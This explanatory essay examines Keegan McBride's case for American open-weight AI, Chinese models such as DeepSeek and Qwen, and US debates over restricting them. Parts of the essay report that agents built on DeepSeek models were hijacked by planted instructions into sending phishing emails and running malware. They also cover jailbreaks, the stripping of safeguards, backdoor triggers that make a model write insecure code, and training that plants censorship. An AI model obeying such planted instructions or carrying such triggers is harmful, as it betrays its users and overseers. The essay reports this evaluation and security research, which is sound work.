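# Keegan McBride on DeepSeek, Chinese open models and American leadership in open-source AI

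## Open-weight models, DeepSeek and McBride's writings

Keegan McBride is a technology policy researcher who has argued since 2024 that the United States and its allies would hurt themselves by restricting openly released AI models, which anyone can download and run. He argues that China intends to supply such models to the world regardless, so Western limits would only remove its competitors. His argument reached a much larger audience in January 2025, when the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American companies, and by April House committees were holding hearings on Chinese AI.

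### Model weights, and what a user can do with them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. The program converts text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it predicts the text better. Training a leading model is expensive, but afterwards anyone with the weights file and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer.

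OpenAI keeps that file private for the models behind ChatGPT, as Anthropic does for Claude. Users of these closed models send their text to a server that the developer or a licensed host controls, and receive an answer. The developer can see how people use the models, turn customers away, and change or retire a model at will.

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify. Users can run such a model on their own machines and keep their data there. They can also train it further on their own material, such as legal documents or text in a language the original developer neglected, and publish the result as a new model, called a derivative. Lauren Wagner, a researcher and investor who had worked at Google and Meta, said on the Just Security podcast in February 2025 that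 some large companies preferred open models because their staff could bring them in-house and test them however they liked. With a closed model, they largely had to rely on the seller's claims.

The same freedom worries governments. In Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (November 2024), McBride and the policy researcher Dean W. Ball conceded that hostile users can remove an open model's safety features and that its developer cannot monitor how they use it. The developer also cannot recall copies. Rivals can copy some of a closed model's abilities too, through distillation, which means training their own model on the closed model's answers without access to its weights. As a sign of this, McBride and Ball noted that Alibaba's Qwen sometimes told users it was Claude. That is at most suggestive, since a model can also pick up such phrases from ordinary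 web pages.

"Open source" should be a stricter term than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, in *Openness Made All of This Possible*, describes open-source AI as a system people are free to use, study, modify and share. Studying a model properly takes more than its weights, and according to the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, the Initiative's definition also requires developers to make the training data and methods public. Few developers do this. DeepSeek has published weights and technical papers but kept its training data private, as have Meta and Alibaba.

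McBride calls open-weight models "open source." The November 2024 essay defines "open-weight" correctly, with Meta's Llama as the example, but then calls Llama, France's Mistral and the Emirati model Falcon "open source" providers. *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race*, which McBride wrote with Matthew Mittelsteadt for Just Security two months earlier, defines closed models by their lack of public source code rather than public weights. This loose usage is common in Washington and mostly harmless, but it matters when McBride compares AI models with Linux, the free operating system. A programmer can read Linux line by line and see why it behaves as it does. Someone who downloads Llama or DeepSeek can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from its training data.

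### DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou, China. According to Wagner, it had about 150 people in early 2025 and recruited only researchers in China. Alibaba, the Chinese internet and cloud-computing giant, was developing its Qwen model family long before DeepSeek became famous. Meinhardt and colleagues describe DeepSeek as putting its scarcer computing power into one flagship model at a time, while Alibaba, supported by its own cloud business, offers Qwen in many sizes for many purposes. More than a dozen other Chinese organisations also release capable open models.

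DeepSeek published the weights of V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 and those of R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, which helps most with mathematics, code and other problems that need step-by-step work. Both models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them, chosen by a routing step, for each fragment of text. A very large model therefore needs only a fraction of the computation its size would suggest. Meinhardt and colleagues credit DeepSeek with a particularly effective version of this design, and connect the interest in efficiency to US export controls, which have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022.

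The two models' licences differed in ways that mattered to anyone who wanted to build a business on them. V3's terms, by the same account, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. R1 came under the MIT License, one of the most permissive in software, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work if they keep the licence notice. Alibaba loosened its terms in the same period. It had restricted some sizes of 2024's Qwen 2.5 to research, but released Qwen3 in 2025 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

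Lennart Heim, a RAND Corporation researcher who studies the computing power behind AI, judged on the February 2025 podcast that DeepSeek's R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, and that V3 was roughly level with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced o1 in September 2024, some four months before R1 appeared, and had already announced a better successor, o3. Such comparisons also rely on benchmark scores, many of which developers report themselves. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later found that many leading models scored differently when it ran the tests.

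The exact ranking mattered little to most users. Meinhardt and colleagues think people took up V3 and R1 because the models were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. DeepSeek's chat app, which ran on V3, overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Investors were alarmed, and the chipmaker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in US history.

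Much of that fright came from the strikingly low training cost DeepSeek reported in its V3 paper. Heim objected that many readers took this for the cost of creating the model, when it covered only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a mass of text. The figure left out the purchase of the chips, the researchers' pay and earlier experiments, including failed ones. It also left out the work on R1, which came later. DeepSeek also had considerable resources. Heim noted that it had been among the first laboratories in Asia with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which it obtained before the export controls began.

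A fair comparison with American companies was impossible because OpenAI and its rivals had stopped publishing what their models cost or how large they were. Brianna Rosen, who hosted the podcast, introduced R1 as reportedly 20 to 50 times less expensive than o1, without separating the cost of building a model from the price of using one. Coverage in those weeks often conflated the two. Heim did not dispute that DeepSeek had made real engineering advances, but he thought they roughly fit a decade-long trend in which reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power each year.

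### McBride's posts and texts

McBride studies how digital technology affects states and the balance of power between them. For most of the period in question they were a lecturer in AI, government and policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford. They no longer hold that post, although their profile at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, still lists it. *Tech Geopolitics* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's notice for a talk in June 2026, is the most recent source for McBride's posts. It gives their main job as Director for Science and Technology Policy at the Tony Blair Institute, the organisation through which the former British prime minister advises governments. McBride is also an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington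 think tank, and a fellow at the Hertie School in Berlin.

McBride wrote several of the relevant texts with others:

- 6 June 2024: Just Security's *Open Source AI*, the first statement of the argument, warns that Western safety rules could leave the open field to Chinese firms.
- 17 September 2024: *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race*, with Mittelsteadt, opposes new export controls on AI software, which is far easier to hide and copy than a chip.
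- 7 November 2024: *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, with Ball, answers calls for tighter limits after Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had used a Llama model.
- 4 February 2025: the Just Security podcast on DeepSeek, with Wagner and Heim, took place about two weeks after R1's release.
- 19 April 2025: the R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, a co-written article that also ran in Real Clear Defense, criticises the Diffusion Rule, a US regulation of January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips and closed model weights.
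- 25 April 2025: Just Security's *Shaping the World's AI Future*, with Kayla Blomquist, argues that wide use of a country's AI may count for more than having the most advanced model.
- 21 August 2025: an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025), with Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI and the hosts Alan Rozenshtein and Kevin Frazier, discusses the state of open model development.
- 19 January 2026: *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper with Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay, Alexander Iosad and Jakob Mökander, advises governments against trying to build every layer of AI themselves.

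The essays of 2024 and 2025 are written for Washington and discuss how America can keep the world on its technology. The 2026 paper is written for the countries that use that technology. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026), it advises them to decide what to control themselves, what to steer through regulation and purchasing, and where to depend on outsiders on negotiated terms. A government that follows this advice will spread its dependence over several suppliers, including American ones.

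### The argument in four premises

The essays of June and November 2024 contain the whole argument between them, and the later texts mostly apply it.

1. Open models will become infrastructure. The June 2024 essay reasons from software: so much of the digital world already runs on free tools such as Linux and the programming language Python that AI will probably go the same way. McBride and Ball add a reason of cost. Training an advanced model is so expensive that most researchers and firms do better to build on someone else's, and for many countries, they write, open models are the only way to take part at all. That last claim goes too far, since a country can rent access to a closed model. It cannot host or alter one on its own authority.

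2. Whoever supplies the infrastructure gains influence. In June 2024 McBride expected the builders and maintainers of open AI to hold "a powerful influence on our shared digital future", and had values in mind as well as market share. Infrastructure that rests on Chinese models would, on this account, carry techno-authoritarian norms with it. The essay does not explain by what mechanism a file of weights on a foreign server would do that.

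3. China will supply open models whatever the West does. McBride and Ball present this as settled Chinese intent, visible in investments that run from chip designs to operating systems. The June essay had offered a history of it, in which Western restrictions on chips and telecoms equipment helped to push China towards open technology in the first place. The history complicates the premise a little. If outside pressure shaped China's choice once, a change in that pressure might shape it again.

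4. Western restrictions on open models would therefore cost the West more than China. By late 2024, McBride and Ball wrote, China had domestic models that matched or beat some American ones, so the loss of Llama would barely slow it down; the version in the Reuters story dated from early 2023. Mittelsteadt and McBride doubted that controls on software would hold anyway. American developers, by contrast, would lose foreign users who had somewhere else to go, and a good part of the world market would pass to America's adversaries "for free".

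## What influence a country gains when others use its open models

McBride's case for American open models assumes that a country gains power abroad when others build on its models. The June 2024 Just Security essay bases this on a comparison with Linux and Python. In November 2024, also in Just Security, McBride and Ball added the high cost of training to the argument and predicted that the country supplying the "building blocks" of AI would gain security advantages.

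Linux is an awkward precedent for gaining national influence through open models. Linux began in Finland and Python began in the Netherlands, but neither country has gained much diplomatic leverage as a result. Much of the benefit went to American firms that built profitable services on the software. Linux users also share the work of maintaining it and can carry on without any particular contributor. Nobody outside Alibaba can produce the next Qwen that way, because the company doesn't release its training data. Users may therefore depend more on the developer of an open model than they did on the developers of Linux. This supports McBride's conclusion but weakens the analogy with Linux.

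McBride's warning about techno-authoritarian values has a different difficulty. On the February 2025 podcast they gave freedom of speech as an example of what was at stake. But in their own history of the internet, Western politicians in the 1990s expected the network to loosen the Communist Party's grip on China, and the party learned to censor it and tighten its control instead. If an American-designed network could serve Chinese censorship, who runs a technology matters at least as much as who designed it. McBride could reply that a language model, unlike a network, will itself produce a position on Taiwan when a user asks.

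"Influence" can mean at least four things: what the model writes, the security risks to its users, dependence on the developer for the next version, and a pull towards the same country's chips and cloud services. A model can bring one of these without the others. Suppose a justice ministry in a mid-sized country downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models, runs it on its own servers and retrains it on local case law, so that staff can use it to summarise files and draft letters.

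### What the model writes

A Chinese AI company can censor on its own servers, by blocking forbidden questions before they reach the model or removing answers before the user has read them. It can also train the model to avoid or slant certain subjects. That behaviour is in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too.

Server filters are easy to observe. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's own service on 646 politically sensitive topics, and the service sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". On the Just Security podcast, Heim said that most of DeepSeek's censorship happened at this level, though he thought some was happening in the model as well. If he is right, the ministry would avoid most of that censorship, because DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot filter anything on the ministry's own servers. Heim also wondered whether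 Beijing would keep letting companies publish models that were less restricted than their apps.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested how much of the censorship was in R1's weights. They drew up 96 sensitive topics using an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, removed any that American models treated as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1's 100% censorship rate on that set therefore follows from how the questions were chosen. In a more informative second test, with 30 new questions on each topic, R1 censored every question on 66 of the 96 topics. It seldom refused outright, and in 97% of the cases in the main set it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China.

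Other models censored far fewer of the same 10,030 questions. V3, which the team ran through Microsoft's cloud, censored about 13%. Six smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output censored 0.3% or less. R1-1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained on 40,000 prompts about censored topics, censored none. Heim was therefore more accurate about V3 than about R1, and a determined user can remove the stock answers by retraining the model.

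Training can also introduce censorship. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a 1,000-example training set for a small Qwen model. The trained model censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. A ministry that tested only for competence would miss the censorship.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body within the US Commerce Department, measured how often models repeat inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. Its September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones across 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of the party's claims as the American models, though the absolute figures are less striking. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn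 Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 matched party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

Language made a larger difference in CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. The model's answers matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with the September ones. The results suggest that a ministry working in Spanish would face little risk of the model repeating party talking points.

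Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, a report with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that Qwen3 aggressively defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang in English but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. They also compared Kimi K2 Thinking's downloadable weights with the chatbot on Moonshot's international website. The weights followed the official Chinese line more closely, so Heim's generalisation about DeepSeek does not hold for Kimi. The chatbot could search the web and gave balanced answers on religious freedom, for instance, although a filter cut some other answers off midway.

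The closest real case to the ministry example is Abeja, a Japanese company that built on Qwen2.5 and received 100 million yen from Japan's economy ministry to develop new models. When Colville and colleagues asked Abeja's model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, its answer included both the allegations and Beijing's denials. One reply stated that the model was Alibaba's product and was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. Its answers about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, depended on the name used in the question. When the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the answer described the islands as Chinese territory since ancient times. The study was qualitative and the researchers asked each question three times, so it can show that a slant survives further training but not how often.

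Some of this influence therefore remains in the ministry's model, but it hardly matters for summaries of tenancy disputes. It would matter more if an education ministry used the same model to teach history, and that ministry should test the model in the language its schools use.

This is still much less than "techno-authoritarian values" suggests. The evidence concerns what models write, mostly about China, and gives no reason to think that using Qwen will lead a state to take up surveillance or censorship. Colville and colleagues do mention cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which locally adapted Chinese models censored human-rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights. But the local operators contributed to these results, and they could have adapted an American open model to do the same. McBride's June 2024 essay also cites China's exports of AI-based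 "smart city" systems. These fit the warning better, but governments buy them as working systems from suppliers under contract, rather than getting them by downloading a model.

### Security risks to users

Because the ministry runs Qwen itself, its files do not go to a company in China, as they would if staff pasted them into DeepSeek's app. Other weaknesses are in the model's weights, so running it locally does not remove them.

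CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found two security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. The first affects agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, for example by reading email, opening files or running programs. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Agents built on the updated R1, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. The second weakness is jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's safety training. With a common jailbreaking technique, the updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

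Hijacking is the greater danger to the ministry. If its model reads incoming mail, a litigant could hide an instruction to the model in an attachment. But that would give China no special influence, because a criminal in any country could do the same.

Chinese models don't necessarily have this weakness. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded that open-weight model, made by another Chinese company, and ran it on their own servers, much as the ministry would. They tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, which placed malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

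Heim's warning about hidden triggers is more serious, because a trigger would give its maker an advantage that other attackers lack. He described research by an American company that trained a model to write sound code until a cue appeared, and then to write code with security holes. A developer could in theory do this to a model it gives away. If that model were running in critical infrastructure, someone who knew the cue could make it misbehave everywhere at once.

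Such a trigger is hard to find because testers would need to know roughly what to look for among billions of numbers. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 measured other things, so their results aren't evidence either way. Retraining the model on case law would not reliably remove a trigger. The ministry could limit the damage by having people check the model's work and keeping the model out of systems where one bad output could do great harm.

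Closed models have the same problem. Heim noted that he was even less able to check them and had to trust the company. He trusted OpenAI and Anthropic more on this point than companies that publish their weights. A government that trusts American companies less might reasonably judge differently.

### Dependence on the next release

Once the ministry has its copy of Qwen, Alibaba cannot take it back. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the ministry's system would keep working, but the model would become outdated and the ministry would have to replace it. Users of closed models can lose access. According to Invezz's *China's GLM-5.2 explained* (2026), Washington ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models.

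Heim thought users could easily switch to another model. He did not consider models "sticky" and said that if Meta published something better than DeepSeek's model the next day, universities and companies would quickly move to it. McBride had just expressed worry that "basically all of academia" had dropped its work and run straight to DeepSeek's new model. McBride drew the opposite lesson from this, but it supports Heim's view, since people who can adopt a model that quickly can presumably drop it just as fast.

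The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (February 2026) is more tentative. It describes two ways open models could tie other countries to the United States or China. In one, which it calls horizontal lock-in, countries and firms may come to depend on a particular family of models, or on the technical standards around it, because they have built so many of their applications on it.

McBride co-wrote the Tony Blair Institute's January paper on sovereignty but seems not to have written its February paper. The press release for the February paper, *Open-source AI critical for middle powers' global standing* (2026), names Guy Ward-Jackson as lead author and does not mention McBride. The paper thanks Ball and Wagner for their advice.

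Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how such dependence might build up. Wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026, and a newcomer will often do best to build on that work. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, likewise treats China's open releases as a source of dependencies that extend the country's reach.

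Leaving Qwen would take work, but the ministry could manage it. It could reuse its case files and test questions with another model, but it would have to repeat the retraining, because the adjusted weights are specific to one Qwen model, and then check the results again. Shared technical standards can reduce the work of switching. The Tony Blair Institute gives the example of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

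Heim's objection applies more to a company than to a country. CAISI judged in July 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Also in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model scored 32% on a test of hacking skill, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and that Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days. A ministry that always wanted the strongest open model could switch from Alibaba to Z.ai and then to Moonshot and still be using a Chinese model.

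To get away from Chinese models altogether, a country needs a good open model from somewhere else. In his example, Heim assumed that Meta would provide one. Some governments already choose American models. Ukraine picked Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model, its acting digital minister writes in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's paper. If such alternatives fell too far behind, a country that no longer depended on Alibaba would still depend on China.

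### Chips and cloud services

The Tony Blair Institute calls the other tie vertical lock-in. By its account, a country that adopts an open model also ends up adopting the chips, software or cloud services that work best with it. The paper's example is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and computing company, which has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

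Heim also traced lasting dependence to infrastructure, but he said that a Chinese company first builds the data centres, the electricity supply and the 5G network, and the model arrives with them. This order affects McBride's argument. The United States can defend its position by publishing better models if countries that adopt a model then adopt the infrastructure behind it. If the infrastructure comes first, the United States also has to offer affordable data centres and networks. Heim said on the podcast that good models alone would not be enough.

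The evidence favours Heim's order, at least for a user like the ministry. Chinese weights do not require Chinese hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on American chips, Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, on the H200 and B200. A ministry that already owns Nvidia servers can use Qwen for years without buying anything from Huawei or Alibaba. Huawei's offer in Africa shows that a popular model can help sell a cloud service, but the customer could have run DeepSeek elsewhere.

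Colville and colleagues report that Alibaba announced new data centres in Malaysia and the Philippines in July 2025, after building others that year in South Korea, Mexico and Thailand. Such facilities let the company sell computing power to governments that have no servers of their own, together with models it has already adapted to its hardware.

McBride and Ball's point about cost is most relevant here, though they did not take it this far. Free weights save a poor country the cost of training a model, but it still has to pay for the machines and engineers to run one. The countries with the fewest alternatives to open models are therefore among the least likely to have servers like the ministry's. If they rent from Huawei or Alibaba instead, a Chinese company stores their files and can filter answers or suspend the service. To leave, they would have to move their data and every system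 that relies on it, which is far harder than replacing one downloaded model with another.

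## Whether Western restrictions would leave open models to China

McBride's claim that Western restrictions would hurt the West more than China depends on China publishing capable open models regardless. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models, a Western restriction would still hurt Western developers, but it would no longer drive their users to Chinese models.

### Why China publishes its models

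On the Just Security podcast in February 2025, McBride described China as "all in on open-source" and said that American pressure had helped push it there. Open technology appeals to a country that fears sanctions because no foreign supplier can withdraw it. McBride's examples were China's support for Linux, its investment in RISC-V (a chip design standard that anyone can use without buying a licence) and its work on open operating systems for phones and computers. McBride could not see how China would manage with closed AI when it had committed to openness everywhere else.

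Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, also connect the policy to American pressure, especially the shortage of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. When a Chinese company publishes a model, developers around the world help improve it, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to it. Open models also suit the state because government offices, banks and the armed forces can run them offline on classified data.

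Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to release open models. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed course after R1 made DeepSeek famous. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said the company also had to be open to enter the American market, where customers would not accept a service run by a Chinese firm. ByteDance, however, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only as a service. According to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers cared more about revenue.

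All this fits McBride's account of how China turned to open models, but it is weaker evidence that China will keep releasing them. China adopted Linux and RISC-V to stop depending on foreign suppliers, whereas Chinese companies have paid to build their leading AI models and could sell them. A company that gives its models away because it is unknown or distrusted has less reason to do so once it has customers.

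### Controls on software

In a September 2024 Just Security article, Mittelsteadt and McBride gave three reasons to expect export controls on AI software to fail. Software is intangible, so it is easy to hide and send across borders. Officials would struggle to tell a controlled AI system from other software without seeing its code. Mittelsteadt and McBride also judged that the open models already available performed nearly as well as closed ones, so a foreign user who lost access to one model could turn to another.

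The first two reasons mainly explain why it would be hard to stop someone from smuggling a closed model's weights abroad. A ban on publication would be much easier to enforce against a large American company such as Meta, which cannot release Llama to the world in secret. Only the availability of other models counts against such a ban, and how much it counts depends on how good foreign open models are at the time.

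Mittelsteadt and McBride accepted some controls. They thought officials could use existing "catch-all" rules, which cover any product that could help someone make nuclear or biological weapons, to block exports of an AI system with that ability. With an open model, officials would have to discover the ability before the developer published the weights.

### The Llama case and the ENFORCE Act

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes the year before. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded that Congress needed the ENFORCE Act to "keep American AI out of China's hands". The bill would have extended export regulations to AI software and support services. McBride and Ball replied in Just Security six days after the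 Reuters report, warning that the bill could effectively prohibit American developers from releasing open-weight models.

They argued that the researchers had gained very little from the outdated Llama 1. By late 2024, some Chinese models ranked in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, so the Chinese military had domestic substitutes.

This is a good answer to McCaul about Llama 1. It doesn't settle what the US government should do about an American model well ahead of anything available in China, because the same researchers would have no domestic substitute for it.

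The ENFORCE Act lapsed without becoming law when the congressional term ended in January 2025. In August 2026, Cheung and Wang wrote that Washington still had no legal tool for controlling published weights.

### The case for restriction

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made a fuller case than McCaul's in August 2026. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. But he wants the government to test powerful models, open or closed, before release and to ban those that fail.

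Users can sometimes strip an open model's safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though the example does not show whether the answer would have worked.

A mistake about an open model is also permanent, because developers lose control once they publish the weights (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) adds that nobody can yet measure dangerous abilities reliably, so some models will pass a badly designed test and then spread worldwide.

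The danger grows as the models improve. *Model Panic*, an R Street Institute article that opposes restrictions, reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, security researchers found that it came close to leading American models at finding software vulnerabilities, and hackers on Russian-language sites were discussing how to remove its safeguards.

Finally, open release gives rivals the results of expensive research for free. Ball, McBride's co-author in 2024, has come to worry about a related problem. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) attributes to him the argument that free models could eliminate the investment needed to build frontier ones. It replies that customers will keep paying for the best models if they are worth the premium. Ball now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, which has an obvious commercial interest in the question.

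McBride best answers the complaint that open models help rivals, since China had comparable models and its companies could distil closed American ones anyway. On misuse, McBride and Ball concede that open release involves a real trade-off but do not say how large a risk would outweigh the benefits. Lauren Wagner, a self-described "open source maximalist", was more explicit on the podcast, saying that the benefits outweighed the risks "at this point in time" and that people should keep watching as models improved.

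McBride could reply that an American ban prevents no misuse if China publishes an equally capable model, but that argument works only for abilities that open models already have. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the best open models about 15% behind closed ones in performance. An American company that published its strongest closed model would therefore release abilities that no Chinese company had yet made openly available.

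The R Street Institute argues that dangerous abilities spread even when developers withhold a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle achieved comparable results on the same code by running older open models in parallel. These results support McBride's doubts about containment. They are also a reason to test open models too, because freely available models could do work that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

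MacCarthy argues that bans on weights can be enforced because most users get models from sites such as Hugging Face and run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would not stop a determined criminal, but it would keep a dangerous model out of ordinary use. MacCarthy accepts that it would not reach offshore servers and proposes cooperating with China to deal with those.

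### Who leads in open models

In 2024 McBride was warning about a possible Chinese lead in open models. By 2026 China had one, on every common measure.

Downloads are the most familiar measure. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, Chinese models overtook American ones in 2025. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) reports that they accounted for 41% of downloads over the year before it appeared. Qwen alone had passed 700 million downloads by April 2026, according to CNAS's *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). These figures count every download of a file, so a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one download, and an automated test that fetches the model every night adds 365 a year.

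Derivatives are better evidence that people are building on a model. Just Security reports more than 200,000 Qwen derivatives, about double Luong's figure for March 2026, although the two may have counted differently. Such counts also give a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as a national language model.

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of competing models, measures use more directly by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that in July 2026 the five models with the most weekly tokens were all Chinese and open-weight, and came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. But developers who shop around for models probably care more about price than most users do, and OpenRouter's counts exclude ChatGPT conversations and models that companies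 run on their own machines.

CNAS also reports that Chinese models went from 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025. That is hard to believe as a share of all AI use, since much of it takes place inside closed services where outsiders can't count it. These percentages more likely describe one marketplace or a similar sample. The growth may well be real, but the figures together show only that China leads in open models, not that it leads in AI use generally.

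No US law restricted open releases while this happened. The ENFORCE Act had lapsed. The Diffusion Rule covered only closed weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

Company choices explain the change better. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed so they could sell access to them. Even Meta, whose Llama was McBride's main American example, offered Muse Spark 1.1 only as a service in July 2026, though it planned to publish the weights of the next version. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai gave away models that were good enough for most work and cheap to run. American chip controls may also have contributed, since they gave Chinese companies more reason to publish, but McBride had warned about restrictions on open models.

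McBride replies that warnings about open source can do harm even if no law follows. On the podcast, McBride said that years of such warnings had "a chilling effect on innovation", and that some companies had avoided certain partners because they were afraid or expected new rules. This is plausible, since a company planning a model a year ahead has to guess what the law will be. But McBride named no company that had held back a release, and Meta continued to publish Llama models while Congress was considering the ENFORCE Act. Fear of regulation also cannot easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic stayed closed, since they had a financial reason to do so.

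### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A closer test of US restrictions on models came in June 2026, although it involved closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. The department was worried about the models' hacking abilities. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

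Lawfare describes the order as the first US export control on an AI model, rather than on the chips used to train one. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone, anywhere, could download it. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its system, Fugu Ultra, as free from the risk of export controls.

Lawfare calls these announcements responses to the order. The marketing certainly was, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to build, and Z.ai would have released it anyway. The announcements also don't show how many customers left Anthropic, or how many of those chose a Chinese model over another American one. Axios found that companies were already moving to Chinese models because they were cheaper.

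Even so, the episode supports part of McBride's argument. Foreign companies that relied on Fable 5 learned that Washington could cut off their access overnight. A downloaded model, whether American or Chinese, would have protected them. If the best models available for download are Chinese, some of these customers will choose them.

### Washington's proposed limits

A month later the Trump administration considered restrictions on open models themselves. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which matched leading American models in several areas, and the White House accused the company of distilling it from Anthropic's Fable. Just Security describes a proposal to restrict American developers' open-weight releases but does not say who proposed it. MacCarthy understood the officials' threats to be aimed at Chinese models. These accounts leave it unclear whether officials seriously considered limiting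 American releases.

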